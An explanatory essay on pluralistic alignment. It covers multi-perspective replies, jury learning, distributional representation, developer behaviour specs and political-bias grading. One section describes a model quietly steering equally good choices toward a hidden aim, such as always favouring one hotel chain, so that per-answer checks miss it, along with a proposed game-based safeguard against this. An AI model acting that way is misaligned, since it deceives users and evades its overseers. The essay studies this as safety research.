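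One earlier system produced replies with multiple perspectives by combining a main model with several models trained on particular communities, then having another model summarise the results. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to produce such replies directly. This takes less computation, but someone still has to choose which perspectives to reward.

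Steerable pluralism means a model faithfully follows a given perspective, such as a moral theory or an organisation's policy. This can turn a disputed question into one that a debate can handle. "Which immigration policy is more beneficial?" may have no answer that everyone must accept, but "Which policy does more for refugees?" gives a judge a standard to apply.

It is hard to decide which perspectives a model may adopt and to represent them fairly. A model told to answer as "a Dutch person" may produce a stereotype, since Dutch people disagree with one another. Sorensen and colleagues recommend considering combinations of attributes in some cases, and they note that a specific moral theory may allow only one faithful answer where a whole population allows many. Describing the standard to apply ("give refugees twice the weight of income") therefore works better than naming a group.

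A model can give a correct answer without following the standard. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether language models could follow the decision policies of different organisations. In one domain, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how closely their decision process matched the policy. For example, two models might reject the same loan application, one because of the applicant's debts and the other because of a factor the lender does not use. The second model would give the wrong answer when the two factors favoured different decisions. Debaters could look for such cases, provided the judge can see the policy.

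Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as a stated population does. If 60% of that population prefers Alaska, the model recommends Alaska 60% of the time. This is useful for trying out a survey before running it, but much less useful for advice, because each traveller sees only one answer and doesn't learn how opinion is split. It also reproduces errors. If 40% of the public thought 91 was prime, the model would call it prime in 40% of its replies. Sorensen and colleagues suggest excluding unreasonable answers first, which helps with the arithmetic error but still gives each traveller a single arbitrary recommendation.

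They also report initial evidence that standard alignment training makes models' answers less representative of the range of opinion in a population. The calculation for Alaska shows one way this can happen.

Developers who train with rewards have to score each reply with a single number. For evaluating models, Sorensen and colleagues recommend keeping a separate score for each objective. One model is then clearly better than another only if it scores at least as well on every objective and higher on at least one. Combining the scores requires weights, and on a question such as immigration, people disagree about the weights. Keeping the scores separate at least lets others see which weights a developer chose.

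### Juries and the choice of annotators

In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, the person using the system explicitly chooses whose views count. The model is trained to predict how each individual annotator would label an item, rather than being trained on combined labels. The user specifies a jury, for example by stating how many members should come from each group. The system draws annotators who fit that description, predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict.

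In the Cheesehead example, a jury of seven Americans and five Dutch people would find the comment harmless, while a jury of five Americans and seven Dutch people would find it derogatory. The verdict depends on who takes part, as it does in ordinary majority voting, but a forum with mostly Dutch readers can change the jury without collecting new labels.

This approach shifts the disagreement from the comment to who should sit on the jury. That disagreement is easier to discuss openly, and people can often agree on a rule for filling the seats, such as matching the forum's readers, before they know which comments it will affect. A more serious worry is that the system predicts what jurors would say without asking them. If it was trained on few labels from Dutch annotators, its predictions of their views may reflect a stereotype, and giving them more seats would then only increase the stereotype's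 influence on the verdict. Developers can test for this by comparing predictions with new labels from the same people, separately for each group.

The jury's majority also overrides its minority. Reporting the vote, such as seven to five, along with the verdict preserves a record of the disagreement, but a moderator still has to remove the comment or leave it up.

Whoever chooses the annotators therefore has to justify the choice, and a good justification depends on the question. For a question of fact, such as whether 91 is prime, the best annotators are those most likely to be right, and a representative sample of the public would be a poor choice. For disputed values, the argument for a representative sample, or one weighted towards the people affected, is that those who lose the vote can still accept it as fair. In the college example, drawing half the annotators from low-income families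 would raise support for the Pell Grant information from 20% to 50%.

A fair procedure can still produce a bad answer. Its defenders can reply that when people disagree about what would make an answer good, they have no agreed standard for checking the result and can reasonably judge only the procedure. This reply does not cover questions that are partly factual. Whether an immigration policy will raise average income is a question for economists, even if the public should decide how much income matters.

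OpenAI has compared the public's views with rankings that GPT-5 Thinking produced by applying the company's rules for model behaviour. People agreed with the rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on principles such as expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity, but disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The average is therefore weak evidence of agreement on contested questions, because people can endorse the principle of objectivity and still disagree about which reply is objective.

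### Keeping free choices from serving another aim

When several answers are equally good, the choice among them can still matter over many conversations. Suppose an assistant recommends hotels, and each trip has ten equally good options, five of them from the same chain. Recommending one of the chain's hotels once is fine. An assistant that did so every time would be serving the chain, but a judge who checked each recommendation separately would find nothing wrong.

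In May 2025, researchers at AISI proposed a safeguard called unexploitable search. It is meant for tasks such as coding and research advice, where many solutions are acceptable and no single failure would be a disaster. It aims to make the model choose among good answers in a way that cannot favour a hidden goal.

Rewarding variety directly would not be enough, because a model could recommend the same hotel in a hundred different wordings. The proposal instead uses a zero-sum game between two AI players:

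1. Bob secretly picks a test that some answers pass and others fail.
2. Alice gives an answer without knowing the test.
3. If her answer passes, she wins.
4. If it fails, Bob wins, provided he can produce an answer that is about as good and does pass.

Bob's best strategy is to pick one of the ten hotels at random and use a test that only that hotel passes. Alice then wins one time in ten. If she recommended one hotel half the time and split the rest evenly among the others, Bob would switch to a test that only one of the others passes, and her chance of winning would fall below 6%. Her best strategy is therefore to choose evenly among all ten, so the chain gets half the recommendations, no more than its share of the good hotels.

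The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The ordinary reward must already identify which answers are good, since the game only governs the choice among them. For every answer that serves a hidden aim, there must be a similar one that scores about as well without serving that aim. If so, at least half of Alice's answers will be harmless. It is plausible that such alternatives exist when a harmful answer is a good answer with a removable flaw, but not when the best available answers all share the flaw. Finally, the players must come close to their best strategies, and the researchers do not know whether training with limited computing power would achieve this. They published the proposal without experimental results.

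One critic pointed out that the game could make a well-behaved model worse. A model that would have given only harmless answers has to spread its choices over all the answers that score well, and up to half of those might be harmful. The proposal's defenders expect only a small minority of high-scoring answers to be harmful, in which case a model choosing evenly among them would seldom pick a harmful one. Developers would have to check this extra assumption for each kind of task.

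The critic preferred to penalise a model for departing from what a skilled person would do next. This directly discourages strange behaviour, but it requires people capable enough to show the model what to do. The defenders did not want to depend on finding such people for research that may exceed human ability.

Choosing evenly among answers is appropriate only when they are equally good, so it does not suit options that cannot be ranked, such as Alaska and Bali.

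### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent first among five values. Two of the others, honesty and supporting human agency, apply directly to open questions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

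*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old. Under the spec, a model given an ambiguous request should try to satisfy all the likely meanings, and ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative where necessary. OpenAI also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" or what a future society should choose. The model may point out a consequence the user has overlooked, such as the likely effect of an angry email, but it should not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts they would eventually make.

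Under these rules, the assistant can describe both destinations to the traveller, ask what she cares about and mention the passport deadline, but it should not book Alaska on the prediction that she would come to agree with that choice. The rules are less helpful for a question like immigration, where users disagree and no single user's intent can settle the answer. For such topics, the February 2025 version of the Spec had rules to assume an objective point of view by default and to present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion when asked. Users could override both rules.

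Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. Dataset builders who drop ambiguous questions also leave models without examples of difficult cases.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, which it published in January 2026 and describes as the final authority on its vision for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character with OpenAI's rules for action. The constitution can itself be indeterminate. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by Mowshowitz, quotes its warning that it will probably be "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory in certain cases". Claude has to interpret it in those cases.

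Anthropic has given Claude more specific instructions on politics, which include avoiding unsolicited political opinions, using neutral terms and describing opposing views well enough that the people who hold them would recognise them, as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic also tested whether models treated requests from opposing political sides alike. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, though newer models have since replaced all of these.

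The scores depend on which AI model does the grading. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs of replies where both sides got useful answers but one was more persuasive or had better evidence. When Claude graded such pairs, it marked them as uneven, apparently because it gave more weight than the other grader to whether the two answers matched in substance and presentation.

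An uneven pair of replies is sometimes correct. If one side's request rests on a false claim about vaccines, an accurate model will give that side a weaker case, and training it to make both replies equally persuasive would reward false balance. Developers need to separate questions that depend on values from those that evidence can settle before they apply such a test.
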